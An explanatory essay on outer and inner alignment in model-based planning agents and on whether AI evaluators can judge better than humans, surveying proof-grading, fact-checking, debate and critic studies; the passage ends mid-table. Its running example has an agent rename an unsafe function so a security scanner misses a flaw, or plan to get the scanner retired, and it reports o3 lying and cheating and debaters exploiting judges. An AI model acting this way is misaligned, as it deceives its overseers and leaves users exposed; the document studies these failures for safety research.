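# Outer and inner alignment when the evaluator judges better than humans

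## Reward, value function and world model in a planning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Alignment researchers call matching the scores to what the designers want "outer alignment", and matching the agent's learned goal to the scores "inner alignment". Training can fail at either one. Does this distinction still make sense when whatever assigns the scores judges better than any human could?

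The question comes from a comment exchange that began in 2025 between Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, and a commenter called Towards_Keeperhood. Byrnes distinguishes outer from inner alignment. Towards_Keeperhood thought this distinction worked poorly for AI that becomes more capable than the humans judging it, but said it might make sense if the scoring were "superhumanly good". Even then, the commenter doubted that Byrnes's picture of the agent would still fit. Towards_Keeperhood also pointed to a different approach, which defines the goal directly on the agent's world model.

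### The parts of the agent

Byrnes has in mind a model-based actor-critic agent. "Model-based" means that the agent learns to predict the world and plans with its predictions. "Actor-critic" means that one part, the actor, chooses what to do and another, the critic, estimates how good the choice is. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes guessed that developers will reach artificial general intelligence with this design. He reasoned that it extends systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and that the human brain, as he understands it, works in more or less the same way. He puts today's large language models in a different class because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation.

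The agent has three learned parts. The world model predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. It uses latent variables, which are internal quantities that stand for things the agent does not directly observe. The value function, also called the critic, estimates how much a plan is worth. The planner searches over possible plans and uses these estimates to pick one.

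The evaluator and the reward function are separate from the agent's learned parts. The evaluator is whatever assigns the scores, which can be a person, a program, a trained model or a combination of them. The reward function is the code that turns the evaluator's verdict into the number used in training. In a chess program, it may be as simple as +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw.

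Suppose an agent maintains an online service that stores customer records. It reads bug reports, logs and source code, and it writes patches. The designers want the service to be secure, meaning that attackers cannot read or change the records. They cannot define "secure" in code, so they start with an evaluator they can build, an automated scanner that searches each patched version for known kinds of flaw. The reward function returns 1 if the scanner finds no flaws and 0 otherwise.

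### One cycle of planning and learning

A bug report arrives: the upload page crashes when a file name is very long.

1. The world model takes in the report and the code and predicts what is likely to follow. One of its latent variables now stands for something no log states outright, namely that the crash is a hole through which an attacker could get in.
2. The planner proposes plans. One is to check the length of the file name before using it. Another is to give the unsafe function a new name, so that the scanner, which looks for that function by name, no longer finds it. The world model predicts where each plan leads.
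3. The value function scores the predicted results.
4. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score. Say that it adds the length check.
5. The scanner runs and finds nothing, and the reward function returns 1.
6. The learning algorithm compares that reward with what the value function had led it to expect, and adjusts the value function. It also corrects the world model wherever the prediction missed.

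The reward function is not used in the first four steps. When the planner compares the length check with the renaming trick, it uses the value function, and the reward can influence that choice only through the updates it caused earlier. Some agents of this family, including MuZero, also predict the reward at each imagined step, but the predictor is also learned and can be wrong in the same way.

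Byrnes expects the cycle to continue after deployment, and he thinks this is close to unavoidable. An agent that learns a new idea in conversation, or breaks a problem into parts, needs some way to learn when the idea or part is worth pursuing. If the value function rates "invent a better microscope" highly, and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make the microscope possible, something has to raise the value of "invent a smaller laser" too. His default picture is one extremely long learning run that starts from random weights.

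### The temporal-difference update

Byrnes assumes that the value function learns by some generalization of temporal-difference learning. The textbook rule is short. Let $s$ be the situation before a step, as the world model represents it, and $s'$ the situation after it. Let $r$ be the reward that arrives in between, and $V$ the value function. Then

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta .$$

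The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The prediction error $\delta$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the agent's new state, minus the value function's estimate for the previous state.

Take the moment at which the length check is ready to submit. Let its current value be $V(s) = 0.5$, let the repaired service with more work ahead have value $V(s') = 0.4$, and set $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The reward is 1, so

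$$\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.86,$$

and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.586. The next time the agent finds a hole and drafts a repair, no reward arrives at the drafting step, but the step leads to a situation now worth 0.586. If drafting had a value of 0.2, its error is $0.9 \times 0.586 - 0.2 \approx 0.327$, and its value goes up to about 0.233. Value spreads backwards in this way from the reward to the steps that led to it.

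If the errors average out to zero in every situation, then $V$ equals the expected sum of discounted future rewards. The update rule is meant to achieve this, but it isn't guaranteed to. Byrnes compares the claim that the value function predicts reward to a source code comment explaining why the programmers wrote the update as they did. The output of the current weights steers the agent at any moment, and those weights also produce an output for situations the agent has never met.

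A more detailed version shows how this can go wrong. Let the value function be a weighted sum of latent variables, $V(s) = \sum_i w_i \phi_i(s)$, where each $\phi_i$ is 1 if its concept applies and 0 if it does not. The update adds $\alpha\,\delta\,\phi_i(s)$ to each weight $w_i$. Suppose that two concepts applied when the agent submitted its patch, "this closes the hole" and "the scanner will find nothing". With the error of 0.86, both weights go up by 0.086. If the two concepts always occur together in training, the rule cannot favor the one that the designers care about. Only the second concept applies to the renaming trick, so the trick's value depends on how credit was divided between the two, which the rewards did not determine.

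The reward function and value function also accept different inputs, which *My AGI Threat Model* describes as a difference in type signature. The reward function takes whatever the programmers feed it, perhaps the state of a button or a camera image, while the value function takes only latent variables of the world model. So a reward function can respond to a pattern for which the agent has no concept yet, and the agent cannot plan to bring that pattern about. Conversely, the value function can evaluate ideas that the reward function does not. For example, a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no innate reward circuit evaluates cosmology. Similarly, the maintenance agent's planner can come up with "persuade the company to retire the scanner", and the value function will score that plan even though the reward function has only ever scored patches.

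### Outer and inner alignment when training searches over whole policies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for a more general situation than a planning agent, in which training searches over whole policies. A policy is the complete rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. The search process, usually gradient descent on the weights of a neural network, is the "base optimizer", and the criterion it uses to select policies is the "base objective". In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected total reward.

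The search may find a network that itself searches through possible plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Not every trained system has one. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

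Outer alignment, in this first use, means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. On the simplifying assumption that the network plans perfectly for its own objective, the relation between the two objectives is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

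Training chooses the weights $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$. That policy is whichever one does best on the inner objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training selects $O_{\text{mesa}}$ only through the policy's behaviour, so any inner objective that yields the same behaviour in training passes equally well.

In the paper's toy example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in every training maze, and earn different rewards only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An agent that walks competently to the red objects in such a maze is "pseudo-aligned", meaning that its objective agreed with the base objective on past data but does not agree with it in general.

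A second toy case shows that the fault need not lie in the data. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay reveals what is being rewarded, because the reward arrives when the lamp lights rather than when the agent presses the button. But an agent whose objective is to press the button behaves identically to one whose objective is to light the lamp, so a process that selects on behaviour cannot distinguish between them.

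Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was conjecture. They judged that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but left open whether later systems would.

### Outer and inner alignment when reward and value are separate parts

Byrnes applies the same terms inside a single agent. For him, outer alignment means that the reward function's rewards agree with what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the learned value function's estimate of a plan's worth agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring. He leaves open what the designers ought to want, so an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell counts as aligned if that is what its programmers intended.

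Humans illustrate both uses, which is one reason people confuse them. In the 2019 use, evolution is the training process, genetic fitness is the base objective, and an adult's desires are the mesa-objective. Someone who decides not to have children is pursuing their own objectives at the expense of genetic fitness. In Byrnes's use, the genome is more like source code that programmers wrote. It contains a reward function, in which pain lowers reward and sweet food raises it, and the value function is what a person comes to like and dislike over a lifetime of such rewards.

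For a mesa-optimizer, it is an open question whether the network contains an objective at all, and researchers would have to find any objective it does contain. Programmers build a value function into a model-based actor-critic agent, so it is goal-directed by design. Once training ends, a mesa-optimizer's actions no longer depend on the base objective, whereas Byrnes's agent keeps receiving rewards and updating on them.

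Continued learning doesn't fully solve the inner problem, because the agent acts on a wrong value before a later reward can correct it. Evan Hubinger made a similar argument in an interview on the podcast AXRP, where he described each new situation as a small deployment relative to all the training that came before it. Correcting the value afterwards helps if the mistake was a bad patch, but is too late if the mistake can't be undone.

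As a possible remedy for pseudo-alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper also suggests a design close to Byrnes's, which pairs a search algorithm written by the programmers with a model trained directly to predict the base objective. This removes one source of trouble, because training now selects the model for accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate prediction would have led to good behaviour. But the data still do not determine what the model should predict outside the situations met in training. Both uses of "inner alignment" share this difficulty, which is why the shared term is defensible.

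Byrnes thinks the split in his version is natural provided the reward is "behaviorist", his term for a reward that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. The scanner's reward is of this kind, as is nearly every reward in the research literature. Under such a reward, he says, a failure can happen in two ways. The agent can be rewarded for doing the wrong thing, or for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. An evaluator that could read the agent's plans and score the reasons would make the split less clear. Whether the split is also a good way to divide up the work is a separate dispute, and Byrnes had doubts about that as early as 2021.

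### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Many researchers call these failures specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming is earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Goal misgeneralization is learning a goal that fits the rewards seen in training but departs from the intended goal in new situations. Byrnes noted in 2025 that he used "outer misalignment" almost as a synonym for specification gaming and "inner misalignment" almost as a synonym for goal misgeneralization. The terms match only loosely, because most people who write about goal misgeneralization are referring to whole policies, as in the 2019 paper.

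The same act by the maintenance agent can be a failure of either outer or inner alignment. Suppose that during training the agent renames the unsafe function, so the scanner finds nothing and the reward function returns 1, even though the vulnerability remains. This is specification gaming, and the fault is in the scoring.

Suppose the designers add a security engineer to the evaluator, who tries to break in after every patch and would have given the renaming trick a 0. The agent never tries the trick in training. Every patch that earns a reward closes a hole and also stops the scanner from reporting it, so the evaluator makes no mistakes. But the agent's value function assigns much of the credit to "the scanner will find nothing". When the agent comes to a hole that is hard to repair months later, its value function ranks the renaming plan first. This is goal misgeneralization, and the engineer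 gives the plan a 0 only after the agent has carried it out.

A customer who sees only the renamed function cannot tell which of these happened. Byrnes made a similar complaint when people used "reward hacking" (another name for specification gaming) to describe OpenAI's o3 model lying and cheating in its work for users. Those users saw the model in deployment, where it received no reward. Training may have rewarded o3 for cheating, or it may never have done so and still have produced a model that cheats elsewhere. Others in that discussion preferred a wider definition, under which an agent can also game a written instruction or a test. Under the narrower definition, telling the two failures apart requires a record of what the agent did in training and what score it got.

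## What it means for an evaluator to be more accurate than humans

The last example assumed that the security engineer's verdicts were always right, but real engineers overlook flaws. Suppose the designers replace her with a trained model and claim that it judges patches more accurately than she does. This claim requires a standard, independent of both the engineer and the model, that determines which verdicts are right. That standard depends on the question being judged.

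### Mechanical checks, slow facts and disputed values

A chess program can determine whether a position is checkmate by applying the rules, without expert judgment. Similarly, a compiler can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, explain that each step in such a proof has exactly one meaning, and that the proof consists of self-contained units with stated premises and conclusions, so a checker can take them one at a time. On questions like these, programs are already more accurate than people, who get tired and skip steps.

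But a mechanical check only settles the question that somebody wrote down. Most research mathematics is not in a formal language, and Barkallah and colleagues note that translating it can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people wanted. The scanner in the maintenance example, also a mechanical check, detects without error whether the code contains a function with a certain name, but the designers wanted to know something else. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how reasoning models are trained, similarly distinguishes mechanical checks, in which a program compares answers with a known solution or runs code against tests, from learned judges, whose scores remain proxies for what the designers want.

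Whether a patch hides a flaw is a question of fact, even if the engineer reviewing it can't tell and the answer may only emerge when an attacker breaks in a year later. "More accurate than humans" therefore has a clear meaning here, but it has to include a time limit, because the same evaluator might beat an engineer who has an hour and lose to one who has a month. To measure such accuracy, researchers need to know the answers in advance. They can plant errors and see who finds them, or they can collect old work in which somebody later discovered a mistake.

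People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a company should accept a patch that makes uploads slower and break-ins less likely, and no later event will show which of them was right. One possible standard is considered judgment, meaning what a person would conclude after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. A more ambitious one is extrapolated preferences, or what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further than any of them actually will. Towards_Keeperhood had in mind the version for humanity as a whole, which alignment researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. An evaluator could in principle be more accurate than a person by predicting the person's considered judgment better than their own first reaction does. But we have to choose a standard before we can call the evaluator more accurate, and a different standard can reverse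 that verdict.

An evaluator can be accurate by one standard and make serious errors by another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) includes a simulated conversation in which a chatbot acts as a life coach for users with problems such as a temptation towards substance abuse. Its replies can be judged by how satisfied the user is right away or by whether the advice does the user good in the long run. An evaluator that measures satisfaction perfectly can give full marks to a reply that encourages the habit, which is a serious error by the long-run standard. Few people would find it hard to choose between the two standards in this case. The choice might be harder in another of the simulations, in which users prefer answers that match their politics and the researchers' own standard is an honest, balanced answer.

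### Three complaints about human reward

Towards_Keeperhood assumed that the reward would come from something like human feedback, and had three complaints about it.

One complaint is that people's rewards are incoherent, in that no single utility function on the person's own world model would produce the scores they give. The engineer might prefer patch A to B on Monday, B to C on Tuesday and C to A on Wednesday. A better evaluator removes the incoherence that comes from fatigue or distraction. This is a modest improvement, since the scanner is also perfectly consistent. If the engineer really does want incompatible things, a coherent evaluator must have resolved the conflict somehow, and there may be no fact about which resolution was correct. Towards_Keeperhood did not seem very worried about this complaint, and thought one might define a tolerable procedure for extrapolating coherent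 preferences from incoherent ones.

Human rewards also depend on beliefs, some of which are false. The engineer approves a patch because she thinks it closes the hole. A better evaluator helps most in cases like this, provided it scores the patch by whether it actually closes the hole. An evaluator that learned to predict her verdicts perfectly would approve every patch that fools her. Towards_Keeperhood also wanted to make sure the agent had no incentive to give people false beliefs. One suggestion was that the AI could model what its operators believe, translate between their concepts and its own, and flag important mismatches.

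Towards_Keeperhood's main complaint was that a human evaluator could only answer "I don't know yet" to some important questions. The example was whether it would be good to fill the universe with computers running a certain kind of program. People can't tell whether anything good would be happening in those computers because they are confused about consciousness. Towards_Keeperhood expected this problem to go beyond a lack of time or information, which a better evaluator could fix. People's current concept of consciousness may not correspond to anything in a more precise account of the world. A person who learned that account might say "this is what I cared about all along", but it is hard to specify in advance how anyone's values should carry over. People may also have values they don't currently know about. An evaluator could know every physical fact about the computers and still need a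 standard for answering these questions.

How much this matters depends on the task. Programmers who only want a better solar cell don't need to resolve the nature of consciousness first. Towards_Keeperhood's worry covers any task whose results people can't assess within a reasonable time, and many such tasks raise only factual questions that take a long time to answer. For those tasks, a more accurate evaluator is the right remedy, if one exists. Towards_Keeperhood asked Byrnes why anyone would expect an evaluator to be smarter than humans at telling good from bad.

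### Why agreement with human labels cannot show it

The most common way to test an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels and count the matches. Suppose the engineer labels patches as secure or insecure and is right 80% of the time. Her labels serve as the answer key for testing four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Right about the patches | Agrees with the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% |
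| As fallible as the engineer, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| Repeats all of the engineer's mistakes and makes no others | 80% | 100% |
| Repeats all of her mistakes and makes as many again | 60% | 80% |

The perfect evaluator agrees with the engineer except when she is wrong, so it scores 80%. The evaluator whose errors are independent of hers scores 68%, because both are right on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of patches and both are wrong on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. The copy of the engineer scores 100%. The least accurate of the four evaluators scores 80%, the same as the perfect one.

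In general, let $a$ be the evaluator's accuracy, $h$ the human's accuracy, and $e$ the share of questions that both get wrong. They are both right on a share $a + h - 1 + e$. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

$$\text{agreement} = a + h - 1 + 2e .$$

If the evaluator's and the engineer's errors are independent, both are wrong with probability $e = (1-a)(1-h)$, and their agreement rises steadily with the evaluator's accuracy $a$. An evaluator that agrees with the engineer more often than a second, equally accurate engineer does would then be more accurate than both. But the evaluator could also agree with her more often because it had learned her blind spots. Telling these cases apart requires knowing $e$, which requires the true answers.

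*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of human-graded AI proofs. Its 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or people who had come close to selection, marked more than 5,000 proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If judges err independently and at the same rate $p$, then $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, which gives an error rate of about 5%. On a test set of 292 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time in a single pass, and 90.8% by majority vote over five passes. Dekoninck and colleagues called this human-level judging.

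That is fair as a statement about agreement, but whether it is fair as a statement about accuracy depends on $e$. If the labels are right 95% of the time, a perfect judge would score about 95%, and a score of 90.8% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 86% to about 96%. The lower figure applies if GPT-5 misses everything that the human judges miss. This is plausible, since most disagreements between the human judges came from an error that one of them had overlooked, and an error that is hard for one reader to see may also be hard for another.

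Errors can also pass from the AI to the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators sorted quotations under subjective headings, and some annotators saw suggestions from a language model. For one heading, GPT-4's score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 when it was graded against labels that people had made with GPT-4's help. To guard against this, Dekoninck and colleagues showed their judges AI summaries of possible flaws without any verdict. They found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with the model that wrote the summaries.

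*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. The researchers split human explanations for preferring one answer over another into separate points, then counted how many of those points each judge also gave. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters, while the smaller o3-mini picked the same winner because that answer was labelled "under 100 characters". The two models matched human choices about equally often overall, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of them. This kind of test can expose a judge that is right by luck, but it can't show that a judge notices more than people do, because the judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that no human listed.

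### Proof grading

In the comparisons from 2025 and 2026, AI judges probably trail experts at marking subtle errors in proofs. The clearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created 48 flawed solutions by taking correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserting mistakes that should cost a chosen number of points out of seven. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large differences in marks more than small ones.

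Agreement between two human graders was 0.76. Agreement between the AI models and the human graders stayed below 0.70, even when the models had a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those, the best result was 0.53. Three of the four models tested in most detail gave marks that were too high, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's marks were about 0.6 points too low. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but the drop without a reference solution matters here because an evaluator meant to surpass people will often have no human solution to consult.

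*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) suggests how AI judges go wrong. Without a reference, its AI grader scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average. In 80% of the 20 cases with the largest disagreements, the proof was polished but contained a basic logical error. A judge may also be worse at spotting the kind of error it makes itself. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's proofs as well as their own, and three of them were least accurate on their own. The model o3 correctly judged about 77% of its own proofs and about 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs.

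Some published results for average marks look much better, but averaging hides mistakes about single proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 AI models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. When Ospanov and colleagues used the same grader's instructions with four other models on their planted errors, the kappa for individual solutions was between 0.26 and 0.55. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but reinforcement learning rewards single attempts, so the score on individual proofs is the relevant one. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* recommends using the grader alongside human verification for individual results.

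An AI evaluator can have low agreement with human graders without having missed anything. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave the same rating for solution quality about 87% of the time, while a language model matched the graduate assistants only about 67% of the time. The assistants often disagreed with each other because one of them had missed an error, whereas the model often disagreed with them because it had found the error and marked it more harshly. A single agreement score mixes disagreement about whether a proof contains a mistake, which is a matter of fact, with disagreement about whether the mistake is "major", which is partly a convention. Agreement between experts also varies. On graduate-level graph theory proofs in *GTBench* (2026), two experts had a kappa of only 0.52 with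 each other under one prompting condition, while the AI judge reached 0.64 with one and 0.55 with the other. That could mean that the AI judge was the most accurate of the three, or that it shared some of each expert's errors.

Tests on research papers with known mistakes come closer to showing that an AI can catch what people miss. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Over eight runs, a checker built on the small model GPT-5.4 mini found roughly 60% of these errors, all of which the authors had missed when they first posted the papers. This doesn't show that the checker is a better reader than a mathematician, because the collection leaves out every error that authors caught before posting. The checker also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of them may have been correct.

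A harder test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements on which expert referees had agreed. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors the referees had reported, and 77% of its objections matched one of those errors. Because the referees' reports were the answer key, the model couldn't have outscored the referees, and a real flaw that they had all missed would have counted as a false alarm.

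### Fact checking

The best evidence that AI can be more accurate than unassisted experts comes from checking the claims in long research reports. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields. The students wrote research questions in their own specialties, AI systems answered with long reports, and the students checked selected claims from those reports. The researchers secretly mixed in some true statements with a clear source and many more that they had altered to make false. Students had to pass this hidden test to receive full payment.

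Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI agents and revised their own verdicts. Huang and colleagues also broke down how verdicts changed during a review, in figures that match the first round. Adding up the rows shows that the agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims but agreed with the experts' original verdicts on at most 56%. Using those verdicts as the answer key would have made the agent look little better than chance, even though it was more accurate than the experts.

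Experts working with the agent did better than the experts or the agent did alone. They switched to the right answer about 80% of the time when they were wrong and the agent was right, and kept their answer about 83% of the time when they were right and the agent was wrong. No expert corrected a mistake when the agent was also wrong, which suggests that the corrections came from the agent's evidence and not just from a second look at the same claims.

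The makeup of the final test set seriously limits what the 60.8% shows. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were deliberately altered, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored about 84%, higher than the experts or the first agent. Only 27% of the other claims in the reports were unsupported. The hidden test therefore mainly measured how often readers missed planted errors, which favors an agent that is more suspicious than people. That advantage would shrink on ordinary reports.

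The strongest agent later scored 87.2% on the whole test set, but the experts had revised many of the labels after reading that agent's arguments, so the agent and the labels may share errors. Huang and colleagues also tried their method on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims labelled by other researchers. The version built on GPT-4.1 matched 84.6% of the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% after experts examined the disagreements and found that the original label was often wrong. Some of that gain is surely real, but the experts reviewed only the cases where the agent and the label differed. The estimate could therefore only go up, and claims on which both were wrong still counted as correct.

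## The view that a better evaluator does most of the work

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Hopeful researchers in the field think that an evaluator that stays ahead of the agent would solve most of the alignment problem. On this view, the agent will sometimes learn the wrong thing, but as long as training continues, the mistake will show up in its behaviour, the evaluator will give that behaviour a low score, and the next update will correct it. The evaluator only has to catch the mistakes that the current agent makes and improve at least as fast as the agent does.

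This seems achievable for two reasons. First, checking work is often easier than producing it. A security engineer who would never have found a vulnerability can usually confirm it once someone shows her an input that triggers it. Second, whatever makes the agent more capable can also make the evaluator more capable, because developers can use a copy of the agent to help judge its work.

The evaluator can even make some mistakes without misdirecting the agent. Let $q$ be the share of the agent's patches that are really secure. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects a share $m$ of the secure patches and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the insecure ones. If an accepted patch earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is

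$$q(1-m) + (1-q)f = f + (1-m-f)\,q .$$

The average reward rises with $q$ whenever $m + f$ is below 1. If the evaluator errs 10% of the time in each direction, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.8q$. It rises more slowly with $q$ than it would without errors, but the agent still gets the most reward by writing only secure patches.

That holds only if the errors fall on patches at random. If the evaluator always accepts one kind of insecure patch, that kind earns 1 while secure patches earn 0.9 on average, so training will favor the insecure kind. Whether a better evaluator is enough depends largely on which of these situations training produces.

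### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Developers can write a reward function for winning the debate even when they don't know the right answer and so can't reward it directly. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, because the opponent can show the judge exactly where an argument for a falsehood fails.

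People seem to judge more accurately after reading a debate between AIs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI consultant argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

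The gain is modest. A coin toss would score 50%, and the debate group started below that, so part of the improvement may come from misinformed people becoming unsure rather than correct. The two groups finished about nine points apart. Weighted voting among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. After debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

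*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker judge produce more accurate reward labels, a question closer to training. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second model agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker judge then accepted or rejected the solution. A program determined the correct verdict, and the researchers scored judges against it using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

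In three of five model pairings, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting the judge hear only the first model. It made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as without it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

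Neither experiment trained a model on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues summarize two 2026 experiments that did. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

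### AI critics and recursive reward modelling

If one good critique provides most of the benefit, developers could skip the debate and give a critic's notes to a human judge. Elasky and colleagues review research from 2022 and 2024 which found that such notes help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models were also better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticize. So the evaluator and the agent improve together, and the outcome depends on which improves faster.

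AI judges still often report problems that don't exist. In *Counsel* (2026), human annotators reviewed critiques that AI judges had written about the work of AI agents, and rated between 43% and 63% of the critiques as fully right, depending on the judge and the task. A person who believed every critique would often be misled, so the critiques are useful mainly to someone who can check them.

A critic can help a model more capable than itself. In one test in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.67% to 75.00%. But in another comparison, which allowed 16 attempts, the strong model did slightly worse with the worst critiques than with none.

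Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses this kind of help repeatedly. People train a first model on a task they can judge, such as listing the parts of a program that a patch affects. That model helps them judge harder work, and their judgments train a second model, which helps them judge work that is harder still. At each step, the people and their assistant together only have to be slightly more capable than the system they are judging.

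Huang and colleagues found that experts checked facts far more accurately with an AI agent's help. This is encouraging evidence about one step of oversight, but little evidence about a long chain of steps. If each step keeps 95% of the right verdicts from the step before and repairs none of the wrong ones, only about 77% ($0.95^5$) of the original right verdicts remain after five steps. Elasky and colleagues also report a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

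### Programs as verifiers

For some tasks, developers can replace the judge with a mechanical check, such as a program that tests code. Yang and colleagues call this the most direct way to get feedback at scale. They cite DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, reasoning models that became strong in mathematics and programming, where such checks are possible.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization, works by comparing attempts at the same problem. The model produces a group of answers, the program gives each a reward $r_i$, and each answer receives an advantage

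$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the program accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong and the tests missed the error, training reinforces it as much as the correct one.

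Tests sometimes accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. For their programming problems, Elasky and colleagues chose a collection whose newer tests make fewer of both errors than the original tests did. They also found that most of the benchmarks they considered were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. Many tasks have no such tests. Developers can then reward a model for being confident, or for giving the same answer on repeated attempts, but a model can earn the second reward by making the same mistake every time. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

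### When good plans are rare

An evaluator that is right 99% of the time can still pass as many bad plans as good ones. Suppose the maintenance agent's planner produces 10,000 plans for securing the service, of which 100 are good, and the evaluator misjudges 1% of the good plans and 1% of the bad ones. On average, it will pass 99 good plans and 99 bad ones.

| Evaluator's error rate | Good plans passed | Bad plans passed | Good share of passed plans |
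|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
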